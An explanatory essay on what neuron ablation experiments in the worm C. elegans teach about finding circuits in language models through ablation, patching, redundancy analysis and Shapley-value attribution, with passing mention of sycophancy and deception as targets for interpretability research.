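# What Neuron Ablation in the Worm Teaches About Finding Circuits for Complex Behavior in Language Models

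## The worm's wiring map and the language model's computation graph

Ablation means removing or disabling one part of a system to learn what that part does. Since about 1980, biologists have used lasers to kill single nerve cells in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and watched how the animal behaves. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, now do something similar when they overwrite the output of one part of a large language model and measure how the model's predictions change. Both groups start with a diagram of the whole system and try to find a circuit, a small part of the diagram that produces a given behavior.

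### The worm and its map

*C. elegans* is a transparent worm, about a millimeter long, that eats bacteria in damp soil and rotting plants. The biologist Sydney Brenner picked it in the 1960s after a long search. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), he wanted an animal with convenient genetics, some interesting behavior, and a nervous system small enough to describe down to the last synapse (the contact through which one neuron affects another). The fruit fly, with some 100,000 neurons, was too complicated, and slime molds had no neurons. The worm had around 300, the same ones in every individual.

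Making the map took 15 years. Nichol Thomson, an electron microscopist, cut worms into slices about 50 nanometers thick. John White built a computer system to trace the cells from slice to slice, but the room-sized machine had 64K of memory and never did the job well enough. So White and the technician Eileen Southgate traced by hand, writing a colored number on each nerve fiber and following it through a stack of photographs. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) puts the total at about 8,000 prints. The team joined overlapping stretches from several worms, one of them a male, which was possible only because worms are so alike. A map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them is now called a connectome.

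Researchers usually study the hermaphrodite, which is in effect a female that also makes some sperm. It has 302 neurons. White and colleagues grouped neurons that differ only in position, which gave 118 classes; later counts give 119. Each class has a short name in capitals, and a neuron's name often adds L or R for left or right, so AVDL is the left member of class AVD. Sensory neurons respond to stimuli such as touch, temperature and chemicals, motor neurons connect to muscle, and the rest are interneurons. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) estimates that about half of all classes are interneurons and about a third are sensory neurons.

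Neurons in the worm connect in two ways. At a chemical synapse, one cell releases a transmitter that acts on the next, so the signal runs in one direction. A gap junction is a channel that couples two cells electrically. Varshney and colleagues treat gap junctions as two-way because nobody has shown that current in the worm's gap junctions favors one direction. The 1986 map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. A connected pair of neurons typically shares around five chemical synapses, and the most found was nineteen, from AVDL onto AVAR.

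The list of neurons has held up since then, but the list of connections has needed additions and corrections. Varshney and colleagues filled a large gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, the nerve bundle along the worm's belly. Then Cook, Jarrell and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*, reexamined the old prints, added new material, and traced connections out to the muscles and other organs, which brought the hermaphrodite's diagram to 460 nodes. They also found that the 1986 map had crossed the fibers of two neurons, DVB and PVT, and had switched the left and right members of the class PVC partway along the ventral cord. Several neurons classed as interneurons turned out to be motor neurons, and vice versa. *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* counts 6,334 links in the 2019 data against 2,990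 in an earlier version. People often call the worm's connectome complete, which is fair for the neurons, but the connections have been complete only as far as anyone had looked.

An electron micrograph can't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell. White and colleagues also warned in 1986 that certain transmitters probably act at a distance, with no visible contact to trace. In Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Oliver Hobert, a worm biologist at Columbia University, compared the connectome to "a road map that tells you where cars can drive" but not where they are driving. Emmons notes that in the nerve ring, the closest thing the worm has to a brain, one can travel from any neuron to nearly any other in a few steps. A map this densely connected allows too many explanations of any one behavior, so choosing among them takes an experiment.

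### The transformer as a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

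Neither kind replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its result to it, and the running total is the residual stream. For a single layer:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + outputs of its attention heads + output of its MLP

Since the sum keeps every earlier contribution, a head in the second layer can write something that an MLP thirty layers later reads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a communication channel shared by the whole model. This shared channel makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. Each node is a component, either an MLP layer or an attention head (sometimes a whole attention layer). An edge is what one component's output contributes to the input of a later one. Every component has an edge to every later component, and no edge runs backward within a single pass through the model.

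By this count, the five models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 components, and the smallest, Google's Gemma 2 2B, has fewer components than the worm has neurons. Splitting the MLP layers of these models into their individual units raises the count to between 229,376 and 350,208. The number of edges grows even faster as the graph gets more detailed. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery (2025)* treats each token position separately and gives each head separate query, key and value inputs. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and values supply what it copies. On one simple sentence-completion task, that makes about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and more than 25 million in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

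A toy case is easier to hold in the head. *All Circuits Lead to Rome (2026)* uses a transformer with one layer, two heads and one MLP. Call the heads A and B, the MLP C, and the incoming token vectors x. The heads read x, and the MLP reads x plus whatever the heads have added:

C = f(x + A + B)

output = x + A + B + C

Here f is the function the MLP has learned. The graph has nine edges: the input x feeds A, B and C; the two heads feed C; and x, A, B and C all feed the output. A circuit is any subset of these edges that someone proposes as the source of a behavior, so even this small graph has 512 candidates.

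In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invented an example that fits this network with little change. Suppose the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize." Head A copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace," MLP C turns the two words together into "Prize," and head B contributes nothing useful. The circuit then has four edges: x to A, A to C, x to C (which carries "Peace"), and C to the output. The other five edges still carry numbers, but this behavior does not depend on them.

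### Ablating a neuron, a component or an edge

The standard tool for ablating neurons in the worm is a laser. *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons* describes how the experimenter focuses a microbeam on the nucleus of one neuron, which kills that cell and leaves those around it intact. Because each neuron sits in a predictable place, the experimenter can kill the same one in many worms. The worm survives, and the experimenter tests what it can still do, for instance by stroking it with an eyebrow hair to see whether it moves away.

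A researcher who removes a component from a model has to replace its output, because the sum still needs a number in that place. The simplest replacement is zero. Others are the component's average output over many texts and its output on a prompt that matches the original but lacks the behavior under study. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability (2023)*, which automated the search for circuits in this graph, reports the objection that zeros and averages may push the model into states it would never reach in ordinary use.

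Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer contrasting prompts because they give the researcher more control. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" are both English, both about a landmark, and both call for a place. If a researcher runs the first prompt and swaps in values from the second, only the components that deal with *which* landmark will change the answer. The experiment therefore can't detect components that handle what the prompts have in common. A component that registers the language of the sentence, for example, would appear to have no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily. An ablation result always concerns a difference between prompts, so a researcher who chooses the contrast poorly can trace the wrong difference.

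In a model the cut can also be finer than a whole component. To ablate head A in the toy network, one replaces A everywhere it appears. To ablate only the edge from A to C, one replaces it inside the MLP's input and nowhere else:

C = f(x + A′ + B)

output = x + A + B + C

where A′ is the replacement value. Head A still reaches the output directly, but the MLP no longer receives its real signal. The laser does the coarser thing, since a dead neuron takes all its synapses with it.

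### Necessary and sufficient

A part is necessary for a behavior if the behavior fails without it, and sufficient if it is enough to produce the behavior. To test necessity in a model, researchers can run the normal prompt, replace the part's value with its value from the contrasting prompt, and see whether the behavior fails. To test sufficiency, they can run the contrasting prompt, insert the part's value from the normal prompt, and see whether the behavior returns.

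Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two tests can give opposite answers. They compare a network in which C requires both A and B with one in which either is enough.

| How C depends on A and B | Overwrite A in the normal run | Restore A in the contrasting run | So A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | The behavior fails | Nothing happens | Necessary, not sufficient |
| A OR B | Nothing happens | The behavior returns | Sufficient, not necessary |

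A researcher who ran only the first test on the OR network would rule out A, then rule out B for the same reason, leaving a mechanism with no inputs. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A late head may depend on an earlier one, which works like an AND, and some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails, which works like an OR.

"Sufficient" also has a weak sense and a strong one. In the Nobel example, restoring the MLP's output is enough to bring back "Prize." But that output already contains the result of everything head A did upstream, so the test shows little about how the model produced the answer. In the stronger test, researchers overwrite everything *outside* the proposed circuit and check whether the behavior survives. To pass, the circuit must include head A and the edges that connect it to the rest. Circuit researchers call the share of the behavior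 that survives this test faithfulness, and they compare it with necessity, the share lost when they ablate only the circuit.

Killing a neuron with a laser tests whether it is necessary for a movement. To test whether the neuron is sufficient to trigger the movement, biologists have to activate it, which became practical once geneticists could give worms ion channels that open in response to light.

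### What it means to localize a behavior

A behavior is localized to the extent that a small share of a system's parts is sufficient for it in the strong sense. It is well localized if 2% of a model's edges preserve 90% of the behavior, but hardly localized if preserving that much takes 60% of the edges. Behavior at the opposite extreme is diffuse, meaning that no small set of parts is sufficient to produce it. No one has set a threshold for "small". Li and Subramani tried circuits ranging from 1% to 30% of a model's nodes.

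Redundancy is easy to mistake for diffuseness. In the OR network above, either A or B is enough to produce the behavior, so removing just one changes nothing, and the behavior can seem to have no particular location. Researchers can also make the opposite error. If a behavior needs hundreds of components at once, removing any one of them may do visible damage, and a researcher may conclude each time that the behavior is located in that component alone. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* lists redundant circuits and behavior spread over many dimensions of the model's activity among the cases in which swapping a single internal state can mislead.

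Anyone who hopes to remove a bad behavior and keep the good ones also needs the circuit's parts to be specific to that behavior. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they ablated its own circuit and, separately, the circuits of the other five. With one common method of scoring components, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the others did on average. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Most of these circuits were small, and most of the tasks depended on them, with Boolean logic the exception. But the circuits largely shared the same MLP layers, so finding them revealed little that was specific to addition or any other task. The circuits became much more specific when the researchers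 used individual MLP units instead of whole layers, so how localized a behavior looks depends partly on the size of the components.

### Why compare a worm with a language model

Interpretability researchers often compare their work to the study of minds and brains. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) liken it to cognitive scientists' problem of finding a level of explanation between biochemistry and outward behavior. They add that a model, unlike a brain, lets the experimenter measure and change every variable exactly. Of all animals, the worm comes closest to allowing this, and its research record is decades longer than that of language models. Neuroscientists disagree about how much the worm's wiring map, or connectome, explains. At a public debate reported in Scientific American, Anthony Movshon said that the connectome by itself "has not explained anything."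 But Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than twenty years, said in the same article that her laboratory looks at the wiring diagrams for every experiment. More recently, Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown.

The behaviors that worry AI researchers are far more complex than a worm's flinch at the touch of an eyebrow hair. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or good judgment. Deception, on most definitions, involves statements or omissions that the model itself represents as misleading and that serve some end. Emmons told Scientific American that once a worm's behavior is more complex than a quick reflex, the pathways behind it "are not simple circuits—they are networks." If the same is true of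 sycophancy and deception in a model with millions of edges, cutting edges may never isolate a small set that produces either behavior. Otherwise, there may be circuits to find, and the worm experiments offer some guidance on how to look for them and how the search can go wrong.

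## What killing single types of neuron explained

### The touch response

A worm backs up when touched lightly on the head and speeds forward when touched near the tail. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) worked out which neurons carry the signal from the skin to the muscles. They could use the wiring map a year before it was published because their team included White, Southgate and others who had drawn it.

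Six cells sense light touch: the ALM pair and the single AVM toward the front, the PLM pair in the tail, and PVM. The team first traced the synapses on paper, from these cells through successive partners to the muscles. This route contained five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons. Biologists now call four of the interneuron pairs (AVA, AVB, AVD and PVC) command neurons because they seem to control whether the whole body moves forward or backward.

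The map could only be used to identify candidates, because the touch cells also have synapses onto many neurons that probably play no part in movement, and the team could not tell the two kinds of partner apart in micrographs. So they used a laser to kill the precursor cells that would have divided to produce the candidate neurons. They let the worms grow and then tested them double-blind, so that the person touching each worm did not know which cells it lacked.

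| Class killed | Place on the map | What the worm lost |
|---|---|---|
| PLM | Touch cell in the tail | Response to tail touch |
| PVC | Interneuron | Response to tail touch |
| AVD | Interneuron | Response to head touch, but only while young |
| AVA | Interneuron | Coordinated backward movement |
| AVB | Interneuron | Coordinated forward movement |

From such losses one can write the circuit as two short chains:

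tail touch → PLM → PVC → motor neurons DB and VB → forward

head touch → ALM and AVM → AVD → motor neurons DA and VA → backward

The motor neurons at the end of each chain fit the same pattern. *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons* notes that killing six of the nine DA neurons specifically impairs backward movement, and killing five of the seven DB neurons does the same for forward movement.

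AVD is the odd entry in the table because the effect of killing it depended on the worm's age. Young worms without AVD did not respond to a touch on the head, but they responded again as adults, even though the dead cells had not grown back. As a worm matures, a second route through AVB joins the one through AVD, and gap junctions form between the three touch cells at the front. The adult circuit therefore works like an OR gate, since either route can produce the response. An experimenter who killed AVD and tested only adults would have seen a normal response and might have left AVD out of the circuit.

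The result has lasted, and later work has mostly added neurons to the circuit. Gray (2005), in *Oxygen and food modulate Caenorhabditis elegans locomotory circuits*, called the touch circuit the only one in the worm that anyone had completely defined. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still lists AVB and PVC in the circuit for forward movement and AVA and AVD in the one for backward movement, but adds RIB to the first and AVE, AIB and RIM to the second.

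### Why counting synapses misled

Biologists then used the same approach to study smell, foraging, egg-laying and feeding. By 2013 they had linked more than 60% of the worm's neuron types to at least one behavior. But they still did not know what most of the *connections* did, and the touch circuit shows how large that gap was.

The heaviest wiring would have been a poor guide to the tail-touch circuit. PLM forms 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes, PVC, was essential, and PLM reaches it through two chemical synapses and two gap junctions. The key connections are an even smaller share in the head, where only two of the 58 synapses from ALM and AVM form the key link to AVD, and both are gap junctions. The same mismatch between synapse count and importance appeared in every worm circuit that biologists had worked out by 2013, and most early guesses about how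 signals would flow through the wiring map were wrong.

One reason is that a count weighs all contacts equally, whether they are gap junctions or chemical synapses and whether they excite or inhibit. Another is that a touch cell does more than control movement. Chalfie and colleagues suggested that its many extra synapses let a touch modify other behaviors. Those synapses may matter a great deal for those behaviors, but an experimenter who only watches whether the worm backs up would miss their effects.

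A single neuron's wiring can support opposite behaviors. The sensory neuron ADL detects a pheromone, a chemical that worms release. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its gap junctions promote gathering with other worms. Which set prevails depends on circumstances such as which neuromodulators are present, so we can't predict what the worm will do from ADL's connections alone.

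The figure of two synapses in 58 also needs care, because it is an inference about edges from an experiment on nodes. The experimenters killed AVD entirely, saw the response disappear, and then used the map to see how the touch cells reach AVD. Nobody cut those two gap junctions while leaving the other 56 contacts in place. The inference is sound, but in a language model, edge ablation can test the same step directly.

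### Taste and smell

Laser ablation worked well for studying smell and taste because the worm's chemical sensors are few and easy to recognize. Most are in the amphids, a pair of sense organs in the head that contain twelve classes of sensory neuron. Cornelia Bargmann and Robert Horvitz killed neurons in these classes to study taste in 1991. In 1993, they and Erika Hartwieg used the same method to study smell.

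These experiments revealed a division of labor among sensory neurons. The ASE neurons detect attractive substances dissolved in water. AWA and AWC detect attractive odors, AWB detects repellent ones, and ASH responds to a range of harmful stimuli. Biologists later used an independent technique to confirm that cells identified by ablation were the primary receptors for the chemicals in question, which is about as good a result as ablation can produce.

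Sometimes a function could be assigned mainly to a single cell. According to *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk*, the right neuron of the ASE pair plays the major role in tracking salt. The left neuron contributes, but the worm can track salt without it.

Killing neurons other than the sensory ones gave much less clear results. Gray reports, on Bargmann's word, that no single ablation abolished chemotaxis, the worm's movement toward or away from a chemical. Killing one pair of interneurons was also usually not enough to stop the worm from steering when it tracked salt, even where other studies had implicated that pair. Gray suggests that the circuit may be distributed, with each neuron doing a small part of the work, or that each ablation may impair one element of the behavior, such as the rate of turning, while other elements compensate and the worm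 still arrives. An experimenter who scores only whether the worm reached the chemical cannot tell these explanations apart. Experimenters could also kill several classes of neuron in the same animal, as biologists did for feeding and for dauer, a dormant larval stage, or measure the movement in finer detail.

Two neurons with the same label may also do different work. AWA and AWC are both labeled as detectors of attractive odors. Itskovits, Ruach and colleagues found in *Concerted pulsatile and graded neural dynamics enables efficient chemotaxis in C. elegans* (2018) that AWA responds to a rising concentration with irregular pulses that help keep the worm on course, while one of the two AWC cells follows the concentration smoothly and triggers an immediate turn when it falls. Killing either cell would make the worm worse at finding food, and an experimenter who recorded only how well it found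 food could not see that the reasons differed.

### Navigation as a matter of rates

Gray took the finer measurements with Joseph Hill and Bargmann. A worm in search of food crawls forward and occasionally changes course. It may reverse for a few swings of the head, or it may make an omega turn, a bend so sharp that the head nearly touches the tail and the body looks like the Greek letter Ω. No one can predict when the next turn will come, but how often the worm turns depends on its situation. If it turns less while conditions are improving and more while they are getting worse, it drifts toward better places without having to work out which way to go.

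Food strongly affects these rates. On a patch of bacteria, the worm makes many short reversals, of one or two head swings, and stays put. In the first minutes after researchers move it to a bare plate, long reversals become 10 to 20 times more frequent and omega turns increase by a similar factor, so the worm searches a small area thoroughly. The researchers call this local search. Half an hour later, both are rare and the worm travels in long, fairly straight runs, which they call dispersal.

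They then killed one class of neuron at a time and counted reversals and turns in five-minute periods. Because the rates varied from day to day, they compared each group of operated worms with intact worms tested on the same day. The person counting did not know which worms had been operated on.

| Class killed | Type | The worm afterward |
|---|---|---|
| AWC or ASK | Sensory | Fewer long reversals and omega turns during local search |
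| ASI | Sensory | Keeps reversing and turning when it should disperse |
| AIB | Interneuron | Skips local search and disperses early |
| AIY | Interneuron | Still searching locally after half an hour |
| AVA | Command interneuron | No long reversals, but omega turns at about the normal rate |
| SMD | Motor | Turns after long reversals average 72° instead of 137° |
| RIV | Motor | Turns after reversals no longer favor the belly side |
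| SMB | Motor | Crawls in exaggerated loops |

The effects become narrower further down the table. Losing a sensory neuron or one of the first interneurons changes how often several movements occur, while losing a motor neuron changes the form of one movement, such as how sharply the worm turns or to which side. Killing several other classes of sensory neuron, including ASE and AWA, had little or no effect here, though they are important for finding particular chemicals.

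Ablation is best at separating behaviors that normally occur together, as the AVA result shows. Worms without AVA hardly reversed but still turned normally, while worms without SMD or RIV reversed but turned badly, so the two movements have separate outputs. Observation alone could easily have suggested a single maneuver with a single cause, because in an intact worm most omega turns come right at the end of a reversal, and a turn is more likely after a longer reversal.

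Gray also killed neurons in combination to learn how one affects another. AWC promotes turning, AIY suppresses it, and AWC has many synapses onto AIY. Worms that lacked both behaved like worms that lacked only AIY. The simplest reading is that AWC works by inhibiting AIY, so once AIY is gone, removing AWC changes little. Comparing single and double ablations can therefore suggest whether a synapse excites or inhibits, which the wiring map does not show.

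The angles for SMD come from modest samples of 27 turns in operated worms and 30 in intact ones, with at least three worms in each group, but the 65° difference is large enough to be credible even so. In the touch experiment, a worm without PVC fails to respond to a touch on the tail, whereas a worm without SMD still turns, only less sharply. "Necessary" therefore describes PVC's role well. For SMD, it means that removing the neurons changed some measured quantity, so the claim depends on which quantity was chosen.

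### How the assay shapes the answer

Gray compared these results with those of other laboratories that had studied nearly the same behavior. The studies agreed well that the interneuron AIB promotes reversals soon after the worm leaves its food and that the interneuron AIY suppresses them later, but they disagreed about the sensory neurons. One group found that AWA and ADL also affected the early search, but Gray did not. Another group, which counted reversals from one to four minutes after the worm left its food, found effects of ASE, AWA and AFD but not of AWC.

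Gray suspected that the studies disagreed because they used different plates. Gray, Hill and Bargmann had tested worms on the same kind of agar they grew up on, so the main change was the missing bacteria. Others had moved worms onto agarose, or onto plates with a different salt balance, which worms can also sense. If worms react to all of these changes, the sensory neurons that seem to control "search after food" will depend on what else the experimenter unintentionally changed. Choosing a contrasting prompt for a language model raises the same problem.

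A new assay changed the function attributed to the neuron AFD. Worms remember the temperature at which they grew up. On a surface that is warmer at one end, a worm that is too warm crawls toward the cold until it reaches the remembered temperature. In 1995 Ikue Mori and Yasumi Ohshima killed neurons, placed the worms on such a surface and noted where they ended up. Without AFD, which senses temperature, worms gathered at the cold end or wandered with no preference. Without AIY, the main recipient of AFD's signals, they also went to the cold end. Without AIZ, which comes after AIY, they gathered at the warm end. This suggested that AFD and AIY push the worm toward warmth while AIZ pushes it toward cold, so removing either side would leave the other unopposed.

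Chung, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis*, had reason to doubt this. Earlier work from the same laboratory had found that normal worms that are too cold show no temperature preference, rather than heading for warmth. There would therefore be no movement toward warmth for a circuit to explain.

They measured what the worm does from moment to moment instead of its final position. Each worm, raised at 20°C, swam in a tiny droplet whose temperature cycled either between 22.8 and 23.8°C, warmer than the worm's remembered temperature, or between 17.2 and 18.2°C. A worm seeking cold changes direction more often while the droplet warms and less often while it cools. Normal worms did this clearly in the warm condition, but not in the cold one.

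Killing AFD weakened cold-seeking in the warm condition and did not strengthen it in the cold condition. Under the two-drive model, in which AFD pushes the worm toward warmth, killing it should have strengthened cold-seeking, especially in the cold condition, where warmth-seeking should be active. Killing AIZ abolished cold-seeking and produced no warmth-seeking at either temperature. Chung and colleagues concluded that the worm has one mechanism, for seeking cold, and that AFD switches it on when the worm is too warm.

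They also used a finer laser, with pulses short enough to cut a single dendrite, the fiber through which a neuron receives its input, without visible damage to fibers half a micrometer away. Cutting the dendrite of one of the two AFD cells had no significant effect, but cutting both dendrites had much the same effect as killing both cells, which indicates that the cells sense temperature at the far tips of their dendrites.

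The new account also explains an old inconsistency. If a worm without AFD has a weak, unregulated tendency toward cold, it might reach the cold end in one trial and make no progress in another, and Mori and Ohshima had seen both. The controls were not perfect, though. Worms that went through every step of having AFD killed except the laser sought cold more strongly than ordinary worms, and the researchers did not know why. To remove AIY, they relied on a mutation that, according to Gray, also eliminates several other cells. But the case against a warmth-seeking drive rests on more than one comparison. It corrects the mechanism inferred from where the worms end up, while the 1995 observation that killing AFD changes where they end up still stands.

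### Predicting an ablation from the map

In all these experiments, researchers used the map to find candidate neurons and the laser to test which ones mattered. Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017), in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, tried to use the map to narrow the candidates further. Checking only for broken paths would rule out every class, because the adult's wiring is so dense that killing any one class still leaves a route from the touch cells to every muscle.

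So they asked how many muscles the touch cells can control *independently*. Suppose that neuron 1 drives muscles 2 and 3, with strengths a and b, and nothing else reaches them:

dx₂/dt = a·x₁

dx₃/dt = b·x₁

Here x is the activity of each cell. Multiplying the first line by b and the second by a makes the right-hand sides equal, so b·dx₂/dt = a·dx₃/dt. Neuron 1's signal reaches both muscles, but their movements always stay in a fixed ratio. Controlling them separately requires a second independent signal. In general, m independent signals can separately control at most m muscles.

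For the whole worm the equations are

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

where A holds the connections, B marks the touch cells that receive the stimulus u, and C picks out the muscles y. The number of independently controllable muscles is the rank of the matrix [CB, CAB, CA²B, …], that is, the number of its columns that one cannot build from the others. The method leaves the strengths of the connections free and uses only the pattern of which ones exist. It therefore avoids the mistake of treating a synapse count as a measure of importance.

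The intact worm can control 89 of its 95 body muscles independently. Yan and colleagues deleted each of 103 neuron classes from the network in turn and recalculated this number. Most deletions didn't change it, but nine lowered it. Repeating the calculation for motor neurons instead of muscles identified three more classes. These twelve include all four pairs of command neurons that Chalfie and colleagues had studied. Biologists already knew that eleven of the twelve affected movement. The twelfth was PDB, a motor neuron near the tail whose function nobody had tested.

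The argument for PDB works like the small example. Five motor neurons bring independent signals to a group of seven muscles, so the worm can control five of them independently. Without PDB there are only four signals, so the worm can control only four muscles independently, even though all seven still receive a signal. By the same reasoning, losing DD04, DD05 or DD06 should reduce control, but losing DD01, DD02 or DD03 should not, although biologists had treated the six DD motor neurons as a uniform class.

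The team then killed the cells with a laser and filmed the worms. Controls received the same anesthetic and handling but no laser. In the 43 worms without PDB, 63.8% of omega turns bent toward the belly, compared with 81.9% in the 35 controls. Killing DD04 or DD05 reduced tail movement, and killing DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect, as predicted. The team did not kill DD01 or DD06.

That is a real success, since the DD result in particular was specific and could easily have failed, but it is narrower than the title suggests. The calculation concerned the response to touch, while the films showed untouched worms moving freely on food. If changes in free movement count as evidence for the method, some known changes should count against it. Killing SMD nearly halves the angle of a worm's turns and killing RIV removes their bias toward the belly, yet neither class is among the twelve. The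 RIV effect even resembles the PDB effect, although the two neurons are at opposite ends of the body. The prediction for AVA was also fragile, even though losing AVA has some of the plainest effects in the literature. When the researchers added or rewired connections at random to mimic errors in the map, AVA was the prediction most likely to disappear.

The same group set out the method's limits in a later review, *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* (Towlson, Vértes and colleagues, 2018). The method can show that the worm loses some control without a given neuron, but not what that neuron does. The calculation for PDB did not predict that the turns would lose their bias; the researchers learned that from the films. They had also entered each gap junction as two one-way connections, and had come to suspect that this overstates how much control the worm has. This matters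 because the worm's key links for touch are gap junctions.

One clear advantage of simulation over the laser is speed. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* applied the same calculation to every pair and triplet of 279 neurons, a total of 38,781 double ablations and 3,580,779 triple ablations.

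## Removing several parts at once

A worm that behaves normally after losing a neuron may never have used that neuron, or it may have another way to do the same job. Killing neurons one at a time can't distinguish these cases. Worm biologists met this problem early. Killing the AVA and AVD neurons together left worms unable to move backward at all, but killing either class alone did not. In other cases the backup was harder to find.

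### Feeding without the pharynx's neurons

The worm feeds with its pharynx, a muscular tube behind the mouth that has its own 20 neurons of 14 types. A membrane separates the pharynx from the rest of the body. In *Pharyngeal pumping continues after laser killing of the pharyngeal nervous system*, Avery and Horvitz (1989) killed different combinations of these neurons and found that feeding consists of two separately controlled motions. Pumping draws bacteria in, and then a wave of contraction called isthmus peristalsis carries them along the narrow middle part of the pharynx toward the gut.

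A single neuron, M4, was both necessary and sufficient for the peristalsis. It was also the only pharyngeal neuron that a worm needed to grow into a fertile adult. No comparable neuron was found for pumping. Worms without the MC neurons did not increase their pumping normally in response to food, but they still pumped well enough to eat. Functional pumping did not require any of the other 12 neuron types either, and pumping continued even in worms that had lost the whole pharyngeal nervous system.

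A later experiment showed that the muscle does need neurons to pump. *Pharyngeal pumping in Caenorhabditis elegans depends on tonic and phasic signaling* describes worms engineered so that every neuron, inside the pharynx and out, carried a channel that shuts the cell down when histamine is present. After 15 minutes on histamine, the worms stopped pumping completely. Mutants that cannot release the transmitter acetylcholine don't pump either. Acetylcholine from neurons elsewhere in the body probably keeps the pharynx pumping after its own neurons have died.

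Avery and Horvitz removed every neuron in the organ, but the backup was outside it and so remained in place. Removing parts together reveals redundancy only among the parts the experimenter chose to remove.

### Four classes and the dauer decision

Food favors normal development in a young larva, while a pheromone favors its becoming a dauer, the dormant form that withstands harsh conditions. Bargmann and Horvitz (1991), in *Control of larval development by chemosensory neurons in Caenorhabditis elegans*, killed four classes of sensory neuron, ADF, ASG, ASI and ASJ, and the larvae became dauers regardless of their environment. Killing smaller subsets of the four did not have the same effect. Such a set is hard to find by blind search because the twelve classes of amphid neuron alone can form 495 groups of four.

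Having to kill all four classes together does not show that they do the same job. The result looks like an OR gate with four inputs, in which any one class is enough to keep the larva developing normally, but that reading is too simple. Schackwitz, Inoue and Thomas (1996), in *Chemosensory neurons function in parallel to mediate a pheromone response*, killed neurons in mutant worms and found that ADF, ASI and ASG hold back dauer formation, while ASJ works in parallel to promote it. ASJ also plays a part in recovery from dauer, which may be why killing it along with the others made a difference.

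Neurons can also back each other up only partially. The neurons AVL and DVB both help the worm defecate. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, by Emma Towlson and Albert-László Barabási, recounts that killing either one impairs defecation and killing both impairs it most. In such cases, it makes more sense to ask how much each neuron contributes to the behavior than whether it is necessary.

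### Dividing credit between parts

Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and scores 1 when it performs the behavior and 0 when it doesn't.

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Score with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Score with B only | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
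| Sum of the two losses | 0 | 2 |

The whole behavior has a value of 1, but the losses from the single ablations add up to 0 on the left and 2 on the right. It is therefore a mistake to treat the loss from removing a part as that part's share of the behavior.

The Shapley value avoids this. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Starting from none, the parts are added one at a time, and each is credited with the change in score when it joins. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. With two parts, if either is enough, the first to join gets 1 and the second gets 0. If both are needed, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Each part comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages one half in both cases.

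For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders R of [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

where v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are intact, Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that come before i in order R, and n! is the number of orders. The values of all the parts always add up to the score of the whole system, provided that the score with nothing intact is zero. A part that never changes the score gets zero, and two interchangeable parts get equal values. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, adapted the idea to experiments that disable several parts of a network at once.

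With three parts, Shapley values can rank the parts. In a simplified version of the adult worm's response to head touch, the touch cells are indispensable, but either of two routes can carry their signal. Single ablations would give the touch cells a loss of 1 and each route a loss of 0, wrongly suggesting that the signal needs neither route. The three parts can be added in six possible orders. The touch cells complete the circuit in four of these and each route completes it in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The routes rank below the touch cells because each can replace the other, but their values are above zero because the signal needs one of them.

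The equal halves in the two-part example do hide something, because the same number describes a pair of substitutes and a pair that must work together. A second quantity, the interaction, tells them apart:

interaction = value of A and B as a single unit − value of A when B is gone − value of B when A is gone

If either part alone is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A negative interaction therefore suggests overlap, and a positive one suggests cooperation.

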